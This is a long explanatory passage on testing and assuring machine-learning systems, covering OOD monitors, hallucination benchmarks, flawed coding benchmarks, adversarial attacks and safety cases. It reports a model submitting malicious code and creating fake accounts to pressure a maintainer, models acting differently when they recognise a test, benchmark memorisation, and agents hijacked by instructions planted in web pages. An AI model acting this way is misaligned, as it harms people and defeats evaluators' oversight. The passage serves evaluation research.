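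Valentin and colleagues call inputs that fail this check "out of model scope", but they use the term differently from Guérin and colleagues. Valentin's negative examples were images cropped so that all four corners of the runway lay outside the frame, so the AUROC measures how well the monitor detects that the runway is missing. It doesn't measure whether the monitor detects when the network has misplaced a visible runway. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels but its mean error was 4.4, because it did much worse on a minority of images. Those are the images on which a pilot would need a warning, and the experiment didn't test whether the monitor would give one.

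## Do these methods carry over to language models and agents?

Suppose the city replaces its roadside classifier with a general model that accepts photographs and text and replies in words. The new model can name a bicycle without being given a list of classes. The city soon also uses it to answer residents' questions about parking. It then lets the model fix bugs in the traffic department's software as an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps using software tools.

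The city still needs to know whether it can rely on the model's answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability for such models as performing their intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially when conditions shift. But the methods described so far mostly assume that researchers know the training distribution, that right answers come from a fixed list, that inputs change only in specified ways, and that a system behaves the same in testing as in use. These assumptions are all less likely to hold for the new model.

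### What counts as unfamiliar

A detector for the old classifier could compare each photograph with 50,000 training images. The new model learned from a large part of the internet, and its developer may not publish the data. Even a full list of the data wouldn't make it clear which inputs are unfamiliar, because the data probably include overturned lorries and bus lanes, but perhaps no overturned lorry in a bus lane at night. The model may also be unable to answer a parking question that contains only common words, because the rule changed last week or the answer is in the city's private records.

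Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that it no longer makes sense to look for classes missing from the training data of models that combine vision and language, because the classes have no clear limits and nobody outside the company that trained the model can check which ones are missing. They ask instead how well training is likely to have prepared a model for a particular object in a particular picture. They count an object as unfamiliar if it has little to do with the main scene, like a bicycle at the edge of a photograph of a market, or has an unusual form, like a bus crushed in a collision.

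To find such objects, they took everyday photographs and street scenes in which people had already labelled the objects. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well each photograph matched the name of each object. They flagged an object for a model if its score was below a threshold or another label scored higher. Their benchmark has about 18,000 hard items, which were flagged for both models, and 22,000 simpler ones, which were flagged for only one.

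They then asked ten models whether each photograph contained the object. Most were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard items than on ordinary ones, and GPT-4o, the best of the models with unpublished weights, was 26% less accurate. Several models failed mainly by missing objects that were there. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the hard items by about 10% for Gemini and two other models. All the models tested are now several generations old.

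It is less clear that unfamiliarity caused these errors. For models with published training data, Lin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the data and a set of items chosen by the same rules. For the other models, they inferred from the drop in accuracy itself that the items were unfamiliar. But a small bicycle half hidden by a market stall is hard to see, and a model could miss it even after training on millions of bicycles. The benchmark therefore measures something closer to model scope, the set of inputs a model gets right, than to distance from the training data, and model scope may be more useful to the city.

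For text, the most direct score is perplexity. A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). The perplexity of a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If four tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, so the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. High perplexity should indicate unfamiliar text.

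Perplexity has the same weakness as the image likelihoods that were higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. Repetitive text has low perplexity whatever its topic, and so does a fluent false statement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found perplexity unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs in summarisation and translation. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the model's internal outputs, worked better. However, those models had been adapted to one task with a known set of examples, so the distance could be measured from those examples.

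### Declining to answer

A language model can also output "I don't know", which the old classifier could not do without a separate detector. Many benchmarks discourage this by giving a point for a right answer and deducting nothing for a wrong one, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, pointed this out when it launched a benchmark that penalises wrong answers.

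The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer:

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The company calls this the hallucination rate. It also reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Any two of accuracy, guessing rate and net score are enough to work out the third. The table does this for four leading models, using figures from Artificial Analysis and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

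| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 13% |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but when it can't answer correctly, it guesses more than half the time. A definite answer from it is about three times as likely to mislead a resident as one from Argon, although Argon gives far fewer answers. OpenAI's newest models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

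The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. A model's factual accuracy and its ability to recognise when it lacks an answer seem to be largely separate, and developers can apparently change the second without much effect on the first.

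Declining to answer is comparable to an alarm from the runtime monitors described in earlier sections. Carbon's guessing rate of 11% means that it avoided giving a wrong answer on 89% of the questions it didn't get right, like a monitor that catches 89% of errors. The benchmark doesn't show how many false alarms there were, because nobody knows how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly. A model can also easily get a low rate by declining everything, and the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, 8%, belongs to a small model, LFM3-1.7B.

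### When the tests reject right answers

The old classifier chose one of ten labels, so checking its answer only required knowing the right label. A bug in a program can have many correct fixes, so benchmarks for coding agents usually run the repaired program through a set of tests and use the result as the oracle.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard benchmark of this kind. It has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report or request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to judge its solution. It succeeds if its version passes the tests that the old code failed and still passes the ones that the old code passed. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version to remove the defective ones.

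OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

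Of the 138 audited problems, 82 (59.4%) were defective. A model had trouble with the audited problems, so the defect rate for the whole benchmark is lower, but those 82 alone make up 16% of its 500 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier put the share of errors at 5% to 10%. A solver without inside knowledge that failed those 82 problems and solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

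The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in a model's training data and could raise its score. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had memorized any of this material. All three could reproduce parts of problem descriptions or original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact code change for a problem when given little more than the problem's identification number.

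The two defects make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. An engineer who didn't know that version would have failed. At this level, a higher score may partly measure how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

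Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) searched automatically for such hidden requirements. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of longer projects, 25 of 98 graded milestones had a test that relied on a name or file path that the description neither stated nor implied. Parts of the projects with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of models much the same. A benchmark with bad tests can still show which of two agents is better, even if its success rates are misleading.

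The gaps were rare in benchmarks whose designers had written or screened each task to fit its tests, so careful construction helps. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on the problems that remain after flawed ones are removed.

Keeping questions private is another safeguard, and it also lets testers check whether models have been exposed to the public ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience. The models scored an average of 0.2 points higher on the private questions, so there was no sign that they had gained from seeing the public ones. For code, FrontierCode 2.0 combines private tasks with a different oracle, which is whether a project's maintainers would accept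 the change. That is closer to what users want than passing a set of tests, although it depends on judgement.

An agent's score also depends on more than the model. In the same month that OpenAI gave up the benchmark, Epoch AI improved the software, tools and usage limits around the models, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, because an agent could otherwise look up the human solution. Testers of image classifiers did not need these precautions, because a classifier has no way to look up the labels.

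### Attacks with no agreed limit

An attack on an image classifier can be defined precisely as changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 so that the network gives a wrong label. Text has no comparable measure of a small change, since swapping one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. People who want a language model to help with something its developer has forbidden also don't need to stay close to any original text. Adding 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives them 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

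*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), a position paper, argues that problems in adversarial machine learning have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. After a decade of work, researchers had made slow progress even on defending against small changes to images, where the attacker's limits and the right answer were both known. With language models, often neither is known. Whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, so two evaluations of the same defence can give different results because they used different judges.

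Measuring resistance to attack also requires a strong attack. PGD moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, but words in a text can't be changed by small amounts. Automated searches therefore work less well on language models, and attacks written by hand have often worked better. If an automated attack fails, this may only show that the attack was weak. Early defences for image classifiers looked strong because they were tested against weak attacks. Companies also change their models and filters without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an evaluation.

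Agents give attackers more ways to supply malicious input. An attacker who can't talk to the city's agent could put instructions in a web page or bug report that the agent will read. The agent may then take a harmful action, such as deleting a file, several steps later.

Certificates are still possible for narrow tasks. Suppose the city uses a small language model only to sort complaints into five categories, and wants the category to stay the same when someone replaces words with synonyms. If each word in a 12-word complaint can be kept or replaced with one of four listed synonyms, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible versions. Bounds like those for images can cover this whole set at once. But the proof wouldn't apply to a complaint reworded in any other way, and the position paper's objection is that most attacks that matter are of this kind.

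### Models that recognise a test

Testers of the roadside classifier could assume that it would classify a photograph the same way whether the photograph came from a test set or the street. A language model can detect differences between the test and operating distributions that reveal it is being tested, such as a company name that sounds invented, and may act differently as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test that July and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often the released product would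 do this.

The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. A tester who had relied only on those answers would have been wrongly reassured about how the model would act.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test, and the lower attack rate alone can't separate these explanations. Let q be the share of runs in which a model believes it is being tested, r₁ its attack rate in those runs, and r₂ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

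q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂.

Suppose a model recognises the test in 80% of runs (q = 0.8), and its attack rate is zero in those runs (r₁) and 10% in the rest (r₂). The test would measure an attack rate of 2%, but in real use, where the model had no reason to suspect a test, the rate would be 10%. If another version of the model recognised the test in 95% of runs, its measured rate would fall to 0.5%, but its rate in real use would still be 10%.

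Testers can estimate r₂ from the runs in which a model doesn't mention being tested. This helps only if models usually say so when they suspect a test, and it leaves few runs to count if they say so in most runs. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't remove the error, just as testing the classifier on more daytime photographs couldn't show how it would do at night.

Developers can also spoil a test by training on cases that resemble it, even if the model doesn't recognise the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved scores on that test, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a rather different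 task. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

The same question arose when researchers retrained image classifiers on generated failures and then tested them on more generated failures. A better score is convincing only if the final test differs enough from the training cases. Kutasov and colleagues could see that one improvement was narrow because they had separate audits. A customer usually can't tell this from a published score alone.

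### What still works

Methods for finding faults in the calculation carry over most directly, because they check whether a program computes what it should, which doesn't depend on what the answers mean. Several of the tools for finding silent errors were built for language models. Coverage carries over less well, since in language models it mainly measures how varied a set of tests is.

Metamorphic testing suits language models because it needs no list of right answers. For example, the city's assistant should give the same answer to "Can I park on Elm Street on Sunday?" and "Is Sunday parking allowed on Elm Street?", and the opposite answer to "Is Sunday parking banned on Elm Street?" Lin and colleagues used pairs of opposite questions in OODBench, asking both whether an image contained an object and whether it did not, mainly to stop models from scoring well by always saying yes.

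The method could also help with exposed coding benchmarks. A tester could consistently rename functions and variables throughout a project and its tests. An agent that understands the bug should still be able to fix it, while one that relies on remembering the original solution would be more likely to fail.

Language models add two complications. They often choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even when the question hasn't changed. The tester therefore has to ask each version of the question many times and compare the results. If a model says yes in 18 of 20 attempts with one wording and 11 of 20 with another, chance is an unlikely explanation. Long answers are also harder to compare, because someone has to decide whether two of them mean the same thing. If the tester uses another language model to decide, that model's mistakes can affect the results.

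There is good evidence that such tests find problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced a testing tool called CheckList. The team responsible for a commercial system that judges the mood of a text used it and found new bugs, even though they had already tested the system extensively. In a separate trial, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 relations of this kind from earlier work and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models.

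These studies concern fairly short tasks, and a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording would pass their tests. They also don't show how often the inconsistencies would matter in use. To find out, the city can check a random sample of its own requests, as it could with street photographs, and draw a new sample when the model or the kinds of request change.

For an agent, the city should sample whole tasks rather than single steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it completes only about 61% of 50-step tasks without an error. Agents often notice and correct mistakes, so the true figure could be much higher, but the city couldn't work it out from single-step accuracy.

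## Can the separate findings be combined into one argument for use?

Suppose the city has debugged the program that trained its roadside classifier, searched for failures, measured robustness and added a monitor. It still has to decide whether to use the classifier. Engineers in many industries make such decisions with an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer typically prepares the case before a major decision, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). An independent party such as an auditor then reviews it, and a regulator or the company's board decides.

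*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Their use has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

### Breaking a claim into parts

An assurance case starts with a claim about a particular use. For the roadside classifier, it might be that in daylight the daily count of each kind of vehicle will be within 5% of the true number. The developer then looks for smaller claims that would together make this one true:

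1. The software in the cameras prepares photographs in the same way as the training program.
2. On an ordinary day, the classifier's errors are too few to move any count by more than 5%.
3. The same is true in fog and rain.
4. If the traffic or the cameras change, the city will notice before it relies on wrong counts.

Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. The developer can check the first by feeding one photograph to both programs and comparing the results, which would expose swapped colour channels. The city can gather evidence for the second by labelling a random sample from its own cameras. Generated images can suggest which kinds of bad weather to worry about, but the third claim also needs real photographs taken in that weather. The fourth needs a monitor and a schedule for labelling new samples.

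The developer also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for attaching evidence to the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack without explaining the connection.

The classifier's 98% accuracy isn't good evidence for the second claim, because the network mislabels half the motorcycles. On a street where 3,000 of 10,000 vehicles are motorcycles, it would miss 1,500 of them. It would also get about 1% of the other 7,000 vehicles wrong. Even if it labeled all 70 of those as motorcycles, it would count only 1,570 motorcycles. The city could improve the network or narrow the main claim to leave out motorcycles.

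### What each approach can support

The four approaches provide evidence for different kinds of claim:

| Approach | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging the training program | The program obeyed the rules that the tools checked, or matched a trusted run | Whether the data suit the use, and which inputs the trained network gets wrong |
| Generating tests | The network fails on these inputs, or a particular search found no failures | How often failures will occur in use, and what other searches would find |
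| Measuring or proving robustness | Accuracy under a stated set of changes is at most one figure (from attacks) or at least another (from certificates) | Changes outside that set, and inputs unlike those tested |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | The monitor flags a known share of certain unfamiliar inputs, at a known rate of false alarms | Wrong answers on familiar inputs, and kinds of unfamiliar input that nobody tested |

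The separate findings don't show how often the system will be wrong in use, which has to be estimated from a labelled random sample. They also don't show that an alarm leads to a safe response. If a car's monitor rejects an image on a motorway, the argument for use has to cover what the car does next and why that is safer than acting on the network's output.

Sampling can't support the most demanding reliability claims. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) mentions aviation requirements as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n bound, showing this directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers therefore try to combine components so that one catches the other's failures, and the argument for use then depends on how the two behave together.

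### A network and its monitor

Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of inputs and its monitor catches 90% of the errors. The remaining 10% of the errors pass undetected, which is 0.1% of all inputs. Then the conditions change, so that the network is wrong more often and the monitor is worse at noticing:

| Conditions | Wrong answers | Share of errors caught | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
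| After the shift | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The network's error rate has risen tenfold and the share of errors the monitor misses has risen fivefold, so fifty times as many errors go undetected.

The calculation in each row uses the rule

P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted, given wrong).

This is always correct if both figures on the right describe the same inputs, but it can mislead when they come from separate tests. Suppose 90% of photographs come from the usual conditions and 10% from the shifted ones. The network's average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. A tester who also weights the monitor's miss rates by share of photographs gets 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14% of errors missed. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.27% undetected errors. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, more than twice as high.

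The difference arises because the network and the monitor get worse in the same conditions. If e is the error rate in given conditions and m is the share of errors that the monitor misses there, then

average of (e × m) = (average of e) × (average of m) + cov(e, m).

The covariance is zero if the two are unrelated. Here it is 0.32 percentage points, which accounts for the whole gap.

The monitor's figure may also have been measured on the wrong kind of input. If it is the share of new classes caught on a benchmark, it leaves out the network's errors on familiar vehicles, so multiplying by it can make undetected errors look much rarer than they are.

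A second network used as a backup raises the same problem. Two networks that are each wrong on 1% of inputs will both be wrong on 0.01% if their errors are independent, but on 0.5% if half of each network's errors fall on the same inputs. Corso and colleagues note that deep networks often lack this independence, although networks trained in very different ways make more varied errors. In one case they describe, combining a network that was 76.5% accurate with a very different one that was 75.5% accurate raised accuracy by 7%.

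Components can be close to independent, but a developer has to check that they are. The three runway monitors in the landing study together caught 48% of errors, close to the figure of about 51% expected if they were independent. The safest check is to run the whole system on one set of labelled inputs and count the wrong answers it accepts under each important condition. This count includes any failures that the components share.

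### Do good results on one measure predict the others?

An assurance case would need fewer tests if a network that did well on one measure reliably did well on the rest. Corso and colleagues tested this on 521 models, 234 from earlier work and 287 they trained themselves. Each model did one of three tasks: identifying animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, or finding cancer in images of lymph node tissue.

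The researchers measured five properties: ordinary accuracy, accuracy kept under covariate shift, accuracy kept under attack, OOD detection and calibration. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Some training methods improve several measures at once, which could make the measures look related. To remove this effect, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by method and subtracted each group's average before comparing the measures. For most pairs, R² was then below 0.2, meaning that a linear relation with one measure accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, so moderate relations could still exist, but they would be too weak for one test to replace another.

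There were a few exceptions. Models that coped better with covariate shift were also better calibrated on all three tasks, mainly because of models adapted from large pretrained networks. More accurate models tended to be slightly less robust to attack. The OOD results deserve less weight because the unfamiliar inputs were random noise and images from quite different fields, which are among the easier inputs to detect.

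Corso and colleagues also averaged the five measures into a single score. Such a score can help researchers compare training methods, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to use a network. A network that scores 0.9 on four measures and zero under attack would be useless as a malware detector, yet its average of 0.72 is higher than that of a network that scores 0.7 on all five.

A larger study seems to point the other way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers on nine measures and found that most of the measures improve together. More accurate networks also kept more of their accuracy on drawings and other unusual kinds of image, relied less on backgrounds, and treated classes more equally. Calibration was largely separate from the other measures. Robustness to attack had no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions such as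 blur, or to unusual kinds of image.

The two studies addressed different questions. Hesse and colleagues pooled all the models, so their correlations include the effect of training on more data, which improved nearly every measure. Corso and colleagues removed the differences between groups. Choosing a better kind of network can therefore help in several ways, but we still learn little about a particular network of that kind from one good score.

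Hesse and colleagues found some sharp trade-offs. One long training recipe left accuracy almost unchanged, at 80% compared with 79% for standard training. The share of accuracy that the networks kept under attack rose from 12% to 47%, but the share they kept on corrupted images fell from 50% to 6%. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would miss both changes. Models that combine vision and language were much better than comparable networks on unusual kinds of image, but their calibration error was nearly eight times as high.

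*CNS-Bench* adds that larger networks did better on altered images mainly because they were more accurate on ordinary images. After correction for ordinary accuracy, size correlated negatively with accuracy on altered images in one family of networks (−0.36).

Hesse and colleagues left out OOD detection because the result depends on the detector as well as the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) studied how training method alone affects detection. It tested 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same design but different training, each with 21 detectors on eight unfamiliar datasets. Some earlier studies had found that more accurate networks were better at detection, but those studies had often varied the networks' design and size as well.

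Across all 56 networks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only 0.04. It was 0.38 among networks with accuracy up to 76%, the standard network's level, and most of these had been adversarially trained. Above 76%, it was −0.08. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, made the outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

Two recent detectors, SCALE and ReAct, got noticeably worse on the most accurate networks, while others hardly changed. A developer who retrains a network to make it more accurate could therefore weaken its monitor without changing the monitor itself. After retraining, an assurance case cannot rely on the old monitoring results.

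### What laws and standards ask for

Certification is a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, explained why neural networks are hard to certify. Standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars assume that people write down the rules a program follows. A network learns its rules from examples, so the requirements must also cover the data and the training.

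A newer car standard, ISO/PAS 21448, covers dangerous behaviour without a fault in the usual sense, but it set no strict criteria for adversarial examples or unfamiliar inputs. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that researchers mostly studied robustness, uncertainty, verification and explanation separately. No method for certifying learned systems existed at the time.

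Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. It gives no numbers for these levels, but providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should guard against where appropriate.

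These rules do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act leaves aircraft and cars mainly to their own sectors' rules.

Official European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and the law presumes that a system that conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, and were still developing the rest. Developers preparing for Article 15 therefore have to justify their own choice of tests and thresholds.

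The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under it, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development, and show that the system can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the NIST framework among the standards that inform the company's approach.

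The European aviation agency EASA issued its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. The guidance comes closest to asking for an assurance case built from the kinds of evidence in the table. The developer must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent them, control the training process, and provide evidence that the trained model generalises and is robust. The developer must then verify the version that will run on the aircraft, since converting a model to run on different hardware can change its outputs.

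Feakins and colleagues oppose a proposal to turn AI safety cases into fixed standards. Safety cases were developed under regulation that sets a goal and leaves the developer to argue how a particular system meets it. This flexibility is useful when nobody knows the right test, but it gives a developer more freedom to choose favourable evidence.

### Arguments that fit a decision already made

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise, which engineers call "paper safety".

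A developer of a neural network can easily do the same, because it can choose among many attacks, datasets, detectors and thresholds. Suppose an inadequate system has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer runs 20 independent tests and reports only the successes, the chance of having at least one to report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and every figure in the report could still be true.

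Some AI safety researchers have objected to safety cases on similar grounds. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt argues safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing after confirming just one convincing case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe a misuse of the method. In their view, a proper safety case begins before development with a list of possible harms, and the developer collects evidence about those harms until the system goes out of service. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests such as simulated bird strikes as one step among many. They accept that much of the work on AI safety cases falls short of this because it concentrates on showing that a finished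 model passes its tests.

Their reply explains how to do the work well, but a company with a fixed release date could still produce the same documents for show. Independent review is a partial safeguard if the reviewers can see failed tests and request new ones. Another proposal would pair each safety case with a "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

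In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, much earlier than a decision about release. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company has now introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI still writes the argument and makes the decision, so the value of these reviews depends on whether they can stop a model from advancing.

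A developer can make selective reporting harder by fixing the claims, tests and thresholds before seeing any results. The city could record in advance that it won't use the classifier if any vehicle count in the labelled sample is off by more than 5%, and publish the result for every kind of vehicle. It would then have to give up counting motorcycles or explain publicly why it changed the rule.
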